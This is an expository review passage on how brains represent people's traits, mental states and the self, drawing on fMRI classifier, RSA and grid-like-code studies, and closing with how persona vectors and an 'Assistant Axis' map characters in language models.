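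Classifiers could distinguish desirable from undesirable traits in many regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and much of the temporal lobes. They could distinguish affective from non-affective traits in similar regions. They did better on desirability than on affect in several regions, and better on affect in none. The maps looked similar when the researchers tested the classifiers on traits left out of training, so the classifiers had not simply memorised the 36 recordings.

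The two contrasts differed greatly in size, so the results don't show that the brain gives more weight to whether people are likable than to whether they are emotional. On a scale from 0 to 100, volunteers rated desirable traits 84 for desirability on average and undesirable ones 15, a gap of 69 points. For affect, the averages were 69 and 46, a gap of 23. Volunteers rated the traits both before and after the scan, and their own ratings were more consistent for desirability (0.93) than for affect (0.47). A classifier will usually do better on a large, clear contrast than on a small, vague one, even if the brain gives both equal weight.

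To show that the brain gives desirability extra weight, researchers would need traits that differ equally on both dimensions. The inequality is still arguably informative about trait words, which differ greatly in how favourable they are.

The study also doesn't show that a good–bad axis is a better description than warmth and competence. Only a few of the 36 traits, such as intelligent, clever and lazy, are about ability. Most are about how someone treats or responds to other people, so the desirable traits on the list are largely the warm ones. A brain that represented warmth but had no general good–bad axis would have produced similar results.

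### Knowledge of people or knowledge of words?

When a volunteer hears definitions of cruelty and kindness, the resulting brain patterns may differ because the definitions mean different things, whether or not the volunteer thinks about a cruel or kind person. This objection applies to many experiments on person space, since most of them use words.

The trait study provides some evidence on this question from GPT-2, an early language model trained to predict the next word. The researchers gave the 36 definitions to a Spanish version of the model and took the activations from its eighth layer. Each sentence had up to 21 tokens with 768 numbers each, which made 16,128 numbers per sentence. They then used RSA to test whether sentences with similar activations also evoked similar brain patterns.

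GPT-2's distances partly matched the distances between brain activity patterns in the upper part of the temporal lobes on both sides and forward into the anterior temporal lobes. The area includes Heschl's gyrus, where the cortex first processes sound. The scores were below the lower estimate of the noise ceiling, so GPT-2's distances missed some of the structure that volunteers had in common. When the researchers fitted an encoding model from the activations to the voxels before making the comparison, the scores rose above the lower estimate but not the upper one.

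The researchers think the match reflects a language-like representation of the traits, which leaves out the personal side of imagining someone. The location of the match supports this interpretation but is also consistent with a simpler one, that the match reflects similar sounds, because sentences that share words also sound alike. So at least part of the activity recorded in these regions probably has little to do with knowledge of people.

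The objection explains the advantage for desirability in the brain data less well. Classifiers trained on GPT-2's activations instead of brain activity scored higher for affect (0.74) than for desirability (0.62), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the brain patterns had reflected only the kind of meaning that GPT-2 captures, affect should have been easier to detect in the brain too. This evidence is suggestive at best, because both scores varied widely between tests (by 0.17 and 0.18) and GPT-2 is a weak model by current standards. Larger models may organise traits, including warmth and competence, quite differently.

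Experiments that identify people by name are less open to the objection, because a friend's name has no dictionary meaning, unlike a word such as "intelligent". Volunteers' ratings of their own friends and teammates predicted which of these people evoked similar brain patterns, and the meanings of the names are very unlikely to explain that result. The problem is harder to avoid in studies of mental states and social groups, because the words on the screen named the concepts under study.

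Knowledge of what trait words mean isn't sharply separate from knowledge of people. Nobody can understand "cruel" without knowing something about how cruel people behave. But a person space is supposed to contain particular people, and someone can know that "cruel" and "selfish" are related words without having judged how cruel or selfish any particular person is.

### Tracking relationships in a game

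If the brain places people in a space, it might use that space as a map. Someone who has walked from home to the station and from home to the market can use a map to find a direct path from the station to the market. A social map would similarly let someone compare two acquaintances they have never seen together, using what they know about each.

*A Map for Social Navigation in the Human Brain* (Tavares, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2015) describes an early attempt to find such a map. In a role-playing game, 18 volunteers imagined they had moved to a new town and needed a job and a home. They talked to six cartoon characters by choosing one of two replies. Some choices concerned power, such as whether to comply with a demand, and others concerned affiliation, such as whether to have a personal conversation. Each choice moved the character one step up or down in power, or one step closer or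 further away in affiliation.

The researchers then drew a line from the volunteer's own position to the character's, and calculated its length and angle. Suppose a boss is 3 steps above the volunteer in power and 4 steps away in affiliation. The line is √(3² + 4²) = 5 steps long, and the cosine of its angle from the power axis is 3/5 = 0.6. A landlord who is 4 steps above in power and 3 steps away in affiliation is at the same distance, but the cosine is 0.8.

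Activity in the left hippocampus, a region important for memory and finding one's way, rose with the cosine. Activity in the posterior cingulate cortex and precuneus varied with the length. The landlord should therefore evoke more hippocampal activity than the boss, while the posterior cingulate cortex should respond equally to both. The hippocampal result disappeared when the researchers replaced each volunteer's coordinates with those from another volunteer's game, so it depended on each volunteer's own choices.

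Affiliation alone did not predict activity anywhere in the brain, and power alone predicted it only in a temporal region that was equally active while volunteers just read the story. Tavares and colleagues take this as evidence that the brain tracks power and affiliation together and from the volunteer's own point of view. This resembles the EEG finding that warmth and competence were inseparable. But to show that one measure predicts activity better than two others, the researchers would have had to test the difference directly, not just find that one passed a significance test and the others failed. With 18 volunteers, a real difference would be hard to detect. They also found that volunteers with stronger hippocampal tracking were less socially avoidant, but the small sample leaves the size of this correlation uncertain. It was −0.52, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.79 to −0.07.

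The game also offered choices only about power and affiliation. The results may show that the hippocampus can track a relationship along these two dimensions, but they can't show that it would use them if the task didn't impose them.

### How fMRI tests for a grid-like code

More recent studies look for a particular sign of a map. In rats, the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, contains neurons called grid cells. Each grid cell fires whenever the rat reaches any of a set of places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Neighbouring grid cells have lattices that point the same way. Researchers think grid cells help an animal keep track of distances and directions.

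An fMRI voxel contains far too many neurons to reveal a lattice. But a lattice of triangles has axes every 60 degrees, and researchers expect slightly more activity when someone moves along one of them than when they move between two. As the direction of movement turns through a full circle, activity should rise and fall six times:

activity = b₀ + b₁ × cos(6 × (θ − φ))

Here θ is the direction of movement and φ is the orientation of the lattice. In a space of competence and trustworthiness, movement means a change in the two qualities. If both increase by the same amount, θ is 45 degrees. For someone whose lattice is at 15 degrees, the formula then gives cos(180°) = −1, the lowest activity. If trustworthiness increases almost four times as much as competence, θ is 75 degrees, and for the same person the formula gives cos(360°) = 1, the highest activity.

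φ varies from person to person and isn't known in advance, so researchers estimate it from part of the data and use the rest to test whether activity is higher for aligned directions. They also repeat the test for four, five, seven and eight peaks per circle, but only six should show the effect.

Researchers call a six-fold signal a "grid-like code" because they don't observe the cells themselves. This caution is justified because the signal often appears in the medial prefrontal cortex too, where it may not come from grid cells. Recordings from neurosurgical patients have found grid-like cells in the entorhinal and cingulate cortex, but no more in the frontal cortex than expected by chance.

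### A hierarchy that nobody had seen

*Inferences on a multidimensional social hierarchy use a grid-like code* (Park, Miller and Boorman, 2021) provides the best evidence for a social map of this kind. Twenty-one volunteers learned how 16 fictional entrepreneurs ranked in competence and popularity. The volunteers saw only two faces at a time, always one rank apart, and learned each quality on a different day. The researchers never showed them the whole arrangement or mentioned a map.

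In the scanner, volunteers chose which of two people would be the better partner for a third. A pair's value was its higher competence rank multiplied by its higher popularity rank. If Kim ranks 2 in competence and 4 in popularity, a partner who ranks 3 in competence and 1 in popularity would give the pair a value of 3 × 4 = 12, while a partner who ranks 1 in competence and 4 in popularity would give it a value of 2 × 4 = 8. Volunteers had never learned these values from feedback, but they chose correctly 98.7 percent of the time.

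In the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, faces that were closer in the two-dimensional hierarchy evoked more similar patterns. Competence and popularity each predicted this similarity separately, but the distance combining them predicted it better than either alone. The relation for each dimension alone was very weak, with a Kendall's tau of at most 0.07 (about 53 or 54 percent of comparisons in the right order).

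Park and colleagues also found a six-fold signal in the entorhinal cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex. The signal varied with the direction from the entrepreneur to each possible partner, as if volunteers were moving straight from one face to another. None of the other numbers of peaks they tested fit the data. When the same volunteers returned more than a week later, their lattices still had a consistent orientation, which makes a chance result less likely.

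This goes further than showing that a region carries information about rank, because the training never included the directions. But volunteers could have made the choice without a map, by looking up four ranks and multiplying. If the signal is real, it suggests that the brain computes directions anyway, but it does not show that the choice depended on them. The experiment also does not show whether people arrange their friends in this way, because the volunteers had spent days learning exactly two qualities and were told to weight them equally.

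The 2024 review *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* classifies this kind of map as world-centred, like a street plan. Results from the role-playing game instead suggested a map centred on the volunteer. These are different findings, although both kinds of map could coexist.

### Moving through competence and trustworthiness

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space*, applied the method to traits closer to warmth and competence. Thirty-eight volunteers first played an investment game in which competence was the rate at which a partner made a profit, and trustworthiness was the share that the partner returned. They then searched for six people by adjusting the heights of two bars, one for each trait. A person's face appeared when the bars matched that person's values.

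Nobody had shown the participants a map of the arrangement, but at the end of the experiment they could place the six faces on one quite accurately. Before training, they saw no reliable difference in competence or trustworthiness between the people who would turn out to be high and low in each. Afterwards, they rated the people in line with what they had learned.

For the main test, volunteers in the scanner watched the bars change for one second, imagined the change continuing for another, and picked the result from three options. The evidence for a grid-like code was partial:

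- Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the left entorhinal cortex was aligned with the lattice orientation estimated from the right frontal pole, at the front of the brain.
- Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporal pole was aligned with the orientation estimated from the right entorhinal cortex.
- Activity in the entorhinal cortex was not aligned with the entorhinal cortex's own orientation.

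The missing alignment in the last item matters most, because the entorhinal cortex is the region best known for grid cells. Liang and colleagues considered whether noisy data from this region could explain the missing alignment, but they found no relation between the noise and the strength of the signal. They had also tried orientations from 12 regions, and only two gave any result. Volunteers with a stronger signal were no more accurate at the task in the scanner.

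A reviewer raised a more basic objection in a report published with the paper by Liang and colleagues. The volunteers saw only bars during the test and could solve it by thinking about lengths, so the signal may reflect a space of shapes rather than of people. Liang and colleagues accept this as a limitation. Park's volunteers saw only faces, so they could not have relied on bar lengths.

Another reviewer questioned whether a grid-like code is the right thing to look for. The test looks for six peaks, which follow from a lattice on a flat, evenly used, two-dimensional surface. Rats' lattices become distorted in mazes and trapezoidal rooms, and knowledge of real people surely has more than two dimensions, so a brain could have an excellent social map and still fail the test. In *Causal role of a neural system*, volunteers considered characters who differed on three social rankings, and a search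 of the whole brain found no region that arranged them by distance in three dimensions. A single null result is weak evidence, particularly as the brain may code three dimensions differently from two, as it does in flying bats. Still, two-dimensional maps may have succeeded partly because experimenters keep building two-dimensional worlds.

### Predicting what someone will feel next

The brain might also use a map of mental states to predict what someone will feel next. If people are more likely to move to a nearby state than a distant one, their current position on the map suggests which states are likely to follow.

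This works only if people know which feelings tend to follow which. In *Mental models accurately predict emotion transitions* (2017), Thornton and Tamir compared people's expectations with records of real emotions. Most of the records came from studies that repeatedly asked volunteers during the day how they felt. If 100 people report excitement and 40 of them report happiness the next time, the probability of moving from excitement to happiness is 0.40. Online raters, who saw none of these records, judged how likely someone in one state was to move to another. Thornton's *Intuition for other people's emotional dynamics* reports that their judgments correlated with the real transitions in all five data sets.

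Raters expected people to move between states that were close in rationality, social impact and valence, and each of the three dimensions contributed to their accuracy. But neither the dimensions nor the overall similarity of the states fully explained that accuracy. People apparently know some things about which states follow which that the map doesn't include. Thornton also notes that the raters had no information about who the person was or what had happened to them.

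In a 2019 brain-scanning study, volunteers judged how strongly various scenarios would evoke each of 15 mental states in another person. Thornton reports in *Seeing the Social Future* that states people expected to follow one another evoked more similar patterns of brain activity. The three dimensions could statistically account for much of this relation.

That last result allows two interpretations. The brain may place likely successors close together so that a person's present state automatically points to the next one. Or it may place similar states close together for some other reason, and similar states happen to follow one another. The best evidence for anticipation comes from transitions that are more likely in one direction than the other. People often feel tired after feeling energetic but seldom the reverse, even though the similarity between the two states is about the same in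 either direction. Ordinary RSA can't detect this difference because it uses correlations between patterns, which are the same in both directions, so the team developed an asymmetric version. Asymmetries in the brain data matched those in the expected transitions, but not the much smaller ones in rated similarity.

Two other results also suggest that the brain anticipates other people's states. Part of the precuneus was more active when one state followed another unexpectedly, as it should be if the brain was correcting a prediction. The patterns also reflected how common each state is in the long run, which depends on the transition probabilities. If a calm person becomes anxious 10 percent of the time between reports, and an anxious person becomes calm 30 percent of the time, people will eventually be calm in 0.30/(0.10 + 0.30) = 75 percent of reports. The summed-state account also uses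 long-run frequencies like these as weights. Together the results make anticipation plausible, but they are correlations, and nobody has shown that volunteers would predict worse if the patterns were different.

The same principle seems to apply to actions, but with different dimensions. *Perceiving actions before they happen* (Thornton and Tamir, 2020) describes six, including how abstract an action is and whether it involves food. *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions* (Thornton and Tamir, 2021) reports five preregistered studies, which found that people know which actions tend to follow which and use these six dimensions to predict them. So if the brain does use maps to predict people, it probably needs more than one, and warmth and competence would not be enough for all of them.

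Prediction may also help create the maps. In *Transition dynamics shape mental state concepts*, Thornton, Rmus and colleagues (2023) invented new mental states and varied how often one followed another. In seven studies, people judged two states to be more alike when they had seen more transitions between them. Because the researchers controlled the transitions, this is evidence that transitions affect at least people's judgments of similarity. Joy and rage may seem far apart partly because people rarely go straight from one to the other.

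## Does the brain represent the self in the same way as other people?

People describe themselves and their friends with the same words, but the brain might not represent both in the same space. People know their own moods partly by feeling them, and they have far more experience of themselves than of anyone else. The self could still be one point in the space the brain uses for other people, though perhaps an unusual one, just as a language model's default character is one of many roles it can play. Or the brain might represent the self in a partly separate space with some axes of its own.

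### More distinct states

In *People represent their own mental states more distinctly than those of others* (2019), Thornton, Weaverdyck and colleagues tested whether people make finer distinctions among their own mental states than among other people's. In two scanning experiments, whose data Weaverdyck and colleagues later reused, volunteers thought about states such as awe in themselves and in other people. For each person, including the volunteers themselves, the researchers averaged the correlations between the brain patterns for all pairs of states. A lower average means the states are more distinct. In two online experiments, people rated how similar pairs of states are for a given person on a six-point scale.

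| People | States | Measure | Whose states were more distinct | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | brain patterns | own, compared with a stranger's | 0.46 SD |
| 35 | 25 | brain patterns | own, compared with a close person's | 0.64 SD |
| 35 | 25 | brain patterns | own, compared with a stranger's | 0.82 SD |
| 46 | 15 | ratings | own, compared with both others' | 0.15 points |
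| 346 | 10 | ratings | a close person's, compared with a stranger's | 0.23 points |

The differences for brain patterns are in standard deviations (SD) across volunteers. If these differences follow a bell curve, 0.46 means that about 68 percent of volunteers had more distinct patterns for their own states, and 0.82 means that about 79 percent did. In the second scanning experiment, the patterns for the close person's states were not reliably more distinct than those for the stranger's (0.10 SD).

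The behavioural effects are much smaller. The identity of the person being rated explained only 0.2 percent of the variance in ratings of mental states in the first online experiment and 0.5 percent in the second. These figures may be too high for mental states in general, because the researchers chose states that had shown the largest differences in the previous experiment. The ratings also showed no significant difference between the self and a close friend.

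A lower average correlation between brain patterns can have several causes. Suppose that each state's pattern consists of a part common to all states, a part specific to that state, and noise, with variances of 40, 10 and 50. The patterns for two different states then correlate 40/100 = 0.40 on average. Any of these changes would lower the correlation to 0.38:

- the specific part grows to 15 (40/105)
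- the noise grows to 55 (40/105)
- the common part shrinks to 37 (37/97)

Only the first means that the brain distinguishes the states more finely. Measuring each state twice would help to identify this case. Two measurements of the same state share both the common and the specific part, so their correlation starts at 50/100 = 0.50. It rises to 0.52 if the specific part grows, and falls to 0.48 in the other two cases.

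Volunteers' own states were probably not more distinct simply because the signal was stronger. Volunteers saw each state equally often for each target person, so the amount of data was the same. Their own states were also more distinct both in the medial prefrontal cortex, which was more active when they thought about themselves, and in the medial parietal cortex, which was more active when they thought about others, so a simple difference in overall activity is unlikely to be the cause.

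Knowledge and attention are harder to rule out. Thornton and colleagues suggest that people may have more information about their own states or think harder about them. In *Through the Self, Clearly*, Thornton also leaves open whether introspection or sheer experience matters more. The strangers were meant to be dissimilar, unlikeable and unfamiliar, so volunteers had several reasons to think about them less carefully.

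Low-energy states such as sleepiness, weariness and peacefulness lost the most distinctness in other people. Thornton and colleagues suggest that the brain has little reason to represent these states finely in others because they matter little to social life. But they are also hard to tell apart from the outside, so the loss could come from knowing less about what other people feel. If that is the whole explanation, the brain needs no separate space for the self, and it would represent a friend's states as distinctly as one's own if one knew the friend well enough.

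### A boundary or a gradient?

If the self belongs in the same space as other people, it might lie at one end of a continuum of social distance, with friends nearby and strangers further away. Chiou, Cox and Lambon Ralph (2022), in *Bipartite functional fractionation within the neural system for social cognition*, compared this idea with the alternative that there is a sharp boundary between self and others. In the scanner, 24 volunteers judged whether phrases such as "sincere to friends" described their present self, their self ten years ago, their mother or Queen Elizabeth II. Each phrase appeared once with each of these four targets, so the choice of phrases could not explain any differences in brain activity between them.

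The two theories predict these distances between patterns:

| Pair | Boundary | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| present self and past self | 0 | 1 |
| mother and Queen | 0 | 1 |
| past self and mother | 1 | 1 |
| present self and mother | 1 | 2 |
| past self and Queen | 1 | 2 |
| present self and Queen | 1 | 3 |

A boundary between self and others and an evenly spaced gradient lead to similar predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The most informative pair for telling them apart is the past self and the mother. These two should be as far apart as the present self and the Queen if there is a boundary, but as close as the past and present selves if there is a gradient.

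Both theories matched the brain patterns in all eight regions tested, and neither did significantly better. In the posterior cingulate cortex, both came close to the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. Chiou and colleagues nevertheless favour a boundary, with social distance as a secondary influence, because of a further analysis. They used hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by joining the most similar items first and then the resulting groups. In the posterior cingulate cortex and the parietal regions on both sides, the tree had one branch for the two selves and another for the mother and the Queen.

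The tree is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method can produce the same two branches when the four people are evenly spaced. If they lie at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line and the method first joins 1 with 2, it next joins 3 with 4. Also, both cues for the self contained the word "self", which may explain some of the similarity between the patterns for the two selves.

There is better evidence that social distance matters both within the self and among other people, whether or not the brain draws a boundary between them. A classifier trained to distinguish the present self from the past self could also distinguish the mother from the Queen, and one trained on the mother and the Queen could distinguish the present self from the past self. The two pairs share no words and the method failed in the primary visual cortex, so the классifier probably did not rely on how the words looked.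 The method worked in the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, so these regions seem to use partly the same code for distance from the present self and distance between other people. Average activity did not reliably differ between the four targets, so signal strength is an unlikely explanation. The regions may instead encode how well people know each target, because people know their present selves better than their past selves, and their mothers better than the Queen.

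If the brain separates the self from other people, the boundary doesn't simply depend on how similar people seem. Most volunteers rated their present self as more similar in personality to their mother than to their past self, but these ratings did not match the activity patterns in any brain region. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the patterns for the present self were separate even from those for the past self, so the division there may be between the present self and everyone else, including the past self.

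*Self-other representation in the social brain reflects social connection* (Courtney and Meyer, 2020) found signs that the brain represents people both in categories and along a gradient of closeness. In the study, 43 volunteers judged their own traits and those of five close friends or relatives, five acquaintances and five celebrities. Patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex fell into three clusters: the self, people the volunteer knew personally, and celebrities. But the closer a volunteer felt to someone, the more the pattern for that person resembled the pattern for the self. Ratings of closeness, similarity and familiarity were so highly correlated (above 0.71) that the researchers couldn't separate their effects. The patterns for a friend and the self may therefore be similar because the volunteer feels close to the friend, or because the volunteer knows a lot about both.

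### Do closer friends look more distinctive?

If the self is the end of a gradient, distinctness might increase steadily the closer people are to the self. Guthrie and Chavez (2024), in *Normativity vs. uniqueness*, tested part of this idea with 111 members of 20 real social groups. Each volunteer judged whether adjectives described five other members of their group. The later study of teammates' traits by Chavez, Guthrie and Kapustka used a very similar design, and the two studies may share data.

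For each of 400 brain regions, the researchers measured how far the pattern for each individual was from a typical pattern for "another person", which was the average of the patterns for all the other people in the study. They calculated relationship strength by combining ratings of friendship, knowledge, liking and similarity.

Closer relationships went with more distinctive activity patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and left anterior insula, but with more typical patterns in parts of the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex. The effects were small. Each unit of relationship strength added about 0.006 to the correlation distance in the first two regions and subtracted about 0.003 in the others. Greater attention to friends or a stronger signal throughout the brain could explain the result in any single region, but neither can easily explain effects in opposite directions.

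Guthrie and Chavez had expected volunteers' trait judgments to be more distinctive for closer friends too, but they were more typical. This may be because people describe friends favourably. If 80 percent of all answers for "happy" are yes, a volunteer who calls every friend happy gives typical answers. Whatever the reason, the distinctive patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex probably don't come from volunteers attributing unusual combinations of traits to their friends.

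The results might instead arise because the brain represents friends more like the self. Courtney and Meyer found that patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex for close people are more similar to the self's pattern, which could also make them less similar to the average other person's. Guthrie and Chavez recorded brain activity while volunteers judged themselves but did not use it in this analysis. Comparing friends' patterns with both the self's and the average person's would show whether the brain represents friends as more individual or only as more like the self.

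### How well can a classifier tell them apart?

*Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing* (Açıl, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest test of whether thinking about oneself and thinking about others evoke different brain activity. Açıl and colleagues trained classifiers, called signatures, on brain scans of 21 adults in Geneva as they judged how well adjectives described themselves or another person, or counted syllables. They then tested the signatures on 211 people in seven other cohorts, which included adolescents and people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

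The signature that distinguishes thinking about oneself from thinking about others was correct in 78 percent of the new tests. Each test compared two brain images, one from each condition, which is easier than labelling a single image. When the researchers trained a new version on four studies at a time and tested it on the fifth, accuracy rose to 90 percent. A signature that distinguished both kinds of personality judgment from the control tasks reached 98 percent. Açıl and colleagues conclude that thinking about oneself and thinking about others share a large common core but differ reliably.

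The researchers rescaled the images to the same overall magnitude, so a stronger response everywhere could not produce these results. Unfamiliarity may have contributed, because the other person in the training study was an actor whom volunteers had only just met. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the people whom volunteers judged in the new cohorts included friends, relatives and classmates. Attention and emotion are harder to rule out. Activity in the insula, thalamus and caudate nucleus, which Açıl and colleagues connect with bodily feelings and reward, counted as evidence that volunteers were judging themselves. Judging oneself may be more emotional even if the brain represents one's own traits in the same way as other people's.

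In another experiment, 49 people in romantic relationships saw ratings, supposedly from strangers, of how likable they or their partner were. The self signature's response was highest for feedback about the volunteer (0.16), lower for feedback about the partner (−0.09) and lowest when there was no feedback (−0.36). The response of the signature for other people did not differ reliably between these conditions. Açıl and colleagues suggest people may treat a partner as an extension of themselves, although feedback about a partner could also make people think about themselves.

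The separation between self and other was about half as large in people with schizophrenia as in matched healthy volunteers (0.19 against 0.39), and it increased with age among adolescents. But the signature came from healthy adults, so a low score could mean either that someone's patterns for self and other are more alike or that they differ in a way the signature doesn't capture.

A classifier can distinguish the self from other people with high accuracy even if the brain represents both in the same space. It needs only one reliable difference, such as their positions in that space. The signatures also use activity averaged over many traits, so they can't show whether the brain arranges those traits differently for the self.

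### The same layout on different axes

Weaverdyck and colleagues found that mental states have a similar arrangement for the self, a friend and a stranger, which seems to favour a single space. This finding came partly from the same scans in which people's own states were more distinct. The two results can both be true if the self has the same map at a larger scale, because the researchers compared the arrangements by rank, and doubling every distance on a map doesn't change which distances are longer than others.

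But RSA compares distances regardless of which voxels produce them. Suppose that going from calm to angry raises the response of voxel 1 by 4 when volunteers think about themselves, and raises the response of voxel 2 by 4 when they think about a friend. The distance is the same, but the directions are at right angles. The brain could therefore use separate sets of voxels for self and others, and RSA would still show a match if the mental states had the same layout in each set.

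A classifier trained on the self and tested on others works only if the brain represents both along at least partly the same directions. *Default egocentrism* used this method for social and political attitudes and found that classifiers trained on volunteers' own support or opposition could identify the attitudes they attributed to others, and vice versa. This suggests a shared axis, though perhaps only a general one for approval and disapproval.

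Christian and Nastase (2026) applied the method to judgments about attention in *Hierarchical systems in the default mode network*. Twenty-eight volunteers pressed a button when they noticed that their own mind had wandered or, in another task, when they thought that the mind of a person in a video had wandered. In the control tasks, they counted their own breaths or that person's. A classifier trained to distinguish the self task from its control also distinguished the other-person task from its control, with accuracies of 54.7 percent in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, 54.0 percent in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and 51.9 percent in the right temporoparietal junction. These accuracies are barely above chance, and a classifier that detected counting rather than thoughts about a mind would transfer just as well, because both control tasks involved counting.

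The posterior cingulate cortex distinguished judgments about one's own mind from judgments about the other person's with 57.4 percent accuracy. No region distinguished the two counting tasks, so the video alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

Brain damage provides some evidence for a partial separation. *Overlapping Functional Representations of Self and Other Related Thought Are Separable* (2021) cites patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex who had difficulty remembering information about themselves but not about other people. The region therefore seems to matter more for the self. But people normally remember information about themselves better than information about others, and the damage might have removed that advantage. This could happen even if the brain represents the self and other people in the same space.

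The brain may also represent the self along a dimension that it doesn't use for other people. *The Self-Concept Is Represented in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (Levorsen, Aoki and colleagues, 2023) found that activity patterns in that region reflected how important an attribute was to the volunteer's identity. To find out whether this dimension is unique to the self, researchers would have to test whether the patterns also reflect how important the same attributes are to a friend's identity.

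The shared codes make two entirely separate spaces unlikely, but it is still unclear whether there is one space with the self in a special place or two spaces that partly overlap. An encoding model could help settle this. If there is one space, voxel weights fitted to other people's traits or states should also predict the patterns for volunteers' own, apart from a constant shift and perhaps a larger scale. If there are two, those weights should fail to predict some reliable differences among volunteers' own traits or states, even when volunteers know the other people well and the data for self and others are equally reliable.

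## How is the space of characters in a language model mapped?

Researchers who study language models can have one model play hundreds of characters and record its activations each time. They have used these recordings to look for directions that correspond to single traits and to study how whole characters are arranged. Brain-imaging researchers have to infer the arrangement of a person space from noisy scans of a few dozen volunteers.

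### Persona vectors

The usual way to find the direction for a trait comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 240 traits. For each trait, a language model writes five pairs of instructions, such as one to be impolite or harsh and one to stay polite. It also writes questions that could bring out the trait without mentioning it. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and another language model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100. Lu and colleagues kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of answers had scores 50 or more points apart. The trait's direction, called a persona vector, is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer.

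Suppose the activations contain only three numbers, which average (5, 2, 1) for impolite answers and (1, 2, 3) for polite ones. The persona vector is the first average minus the second, or (4, 0, −2). The middle number is zero because it is the same in both averages. Anything else the two sets of answers share, such as the subject of the questions, cancels in the same way. Any other difference between them stays in the vector, so if impolite answers also tend to be shorter, the vector partly reflects length.

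Researchers then test the vector by steering. Adding half of it raises the first number by 2 and lowers the third by 1, and the judge checks whether the answers become ruder, although no instruction asked for rudeness. Other work has since used *Persona Vectors* as a template. For example, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per trait, and measures the effect as the judge's score with steering minus the score without it. The steering has to be weak enough to keep the text coherent. A successful test doesn't show that the vector contains only the trait, because steering may make the answers shorter as well as ruder.

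### From 275 roles to a persona space

Lu and colleagues also wanted to know how whole characters differ. They studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations anyone can record. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The researchers took these steps:

1. With help from a language model, they listed 275 human and nonhuman roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and produced five instructions for playing each one.
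2. They prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, including one about people who take credit for others' work.
3. They had each model answer every question under every instruction, which gave 5 × 240 = 1,200 answers per role and 330,000 in total.
4. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying itself as an AI, or didn't play it.
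5. They averaged the activations from the middle layer over all the tokens in a role's answers, separately for full and partial role-play, and required at least ten answers.
6. They subtracted the overall mean from these averages, which they call role vectors, and ran a PCA.

The last column below comes from a second PCA, on the persona vectors for the 240 traits.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance among roles | The same for traits |
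|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

These numbers are small for activations with thousands of entries, but nineteen is still far more than the two or three dimensions in most theories of person perception. The remaining 30 percent of the variance is spread over hundreds more components.

The filtering may have shaped the map. Qwen has 463 role vectors from 275 roles, so at least 188 roles appear twice, once for full and once for partial role-play. Role-play counts as partial when the model still identifies itself as an AI. Some of the variation PCA finds must therefore reflect how far the model dropped its usual identity. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trait map has no such split and its first component looks similar. One end has traits that developers would want in an assistant (conscientious, methodical,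 calm) and the other has traits they would discourage (flippant, mercurial, bitter).

Lu and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in activations the persona components explain in ordinary use. Across 18,777 replies to messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations, the components explained 19.4 to 33.6 percent, depending on the model. The researchers think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies. The explained share still seems large, since the models were presumably in their default character for most of these conversations. If their character hardly varied, the components must also reflect something else, such as subject or style.

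### What the components mean

Activations from different models don't share coordinates, so Lu and colleagues compared the models indirectly, much as RSA compares brains. For each model, they measured how closely every role vector aligned with a component, then correlated these measurements between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between either of them and Gemma. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's third component was almost uncorrelated with theirs.

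These roles lie near the two ends of each component:

| Component | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bohemian, bard / engineer | bohemian, trickster / evaluator, consultant | ghost, bard / tutor, consultant |
| 2 | amateur / synthesizer, theorist | swarm, hive / teenager, amateur | swarm, hive / teenager, amateur |
| 3 | philosopher / tutor, instructor | caregiver, healer / hacker, spy | idealist, altruist / robot, mathematician |

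The first component runs from theatrical and fantastical characters to professional ones who act much as a chatbot usually does. Lu and colleagues describe the second as running from collective to individual in Qwen and Llama, and from informal to systematic in Gemma. They chose these labels by looking at the roles, and they put question marks after their labels for the third component. It is easier to judge whether any of the axes amounts to warmth or competence from maps of traits, such as the one by Geng and colleagues, than from lists of roles.

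### The Assistant Axis

To find where the default character lies, the researchers had each model answer the same 240 questions with neutral instructions or none. They left these answers out of the PCA and placed their average on the finished map. The default character was extreme on only one of the ten components they checked. On a scale where the roles range from 0 to 100, it was 3 points from one end of the first component and between 27 and 50 points from the nearer end of each of the others. The generalist role was among the most similar to the default character in all three models, while fools, zealots and poets were among the least similar.

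This led Lu and colleagues to define the Assistant Axis directly:

Assistant Axis = average for the default character − average of all fully played roles

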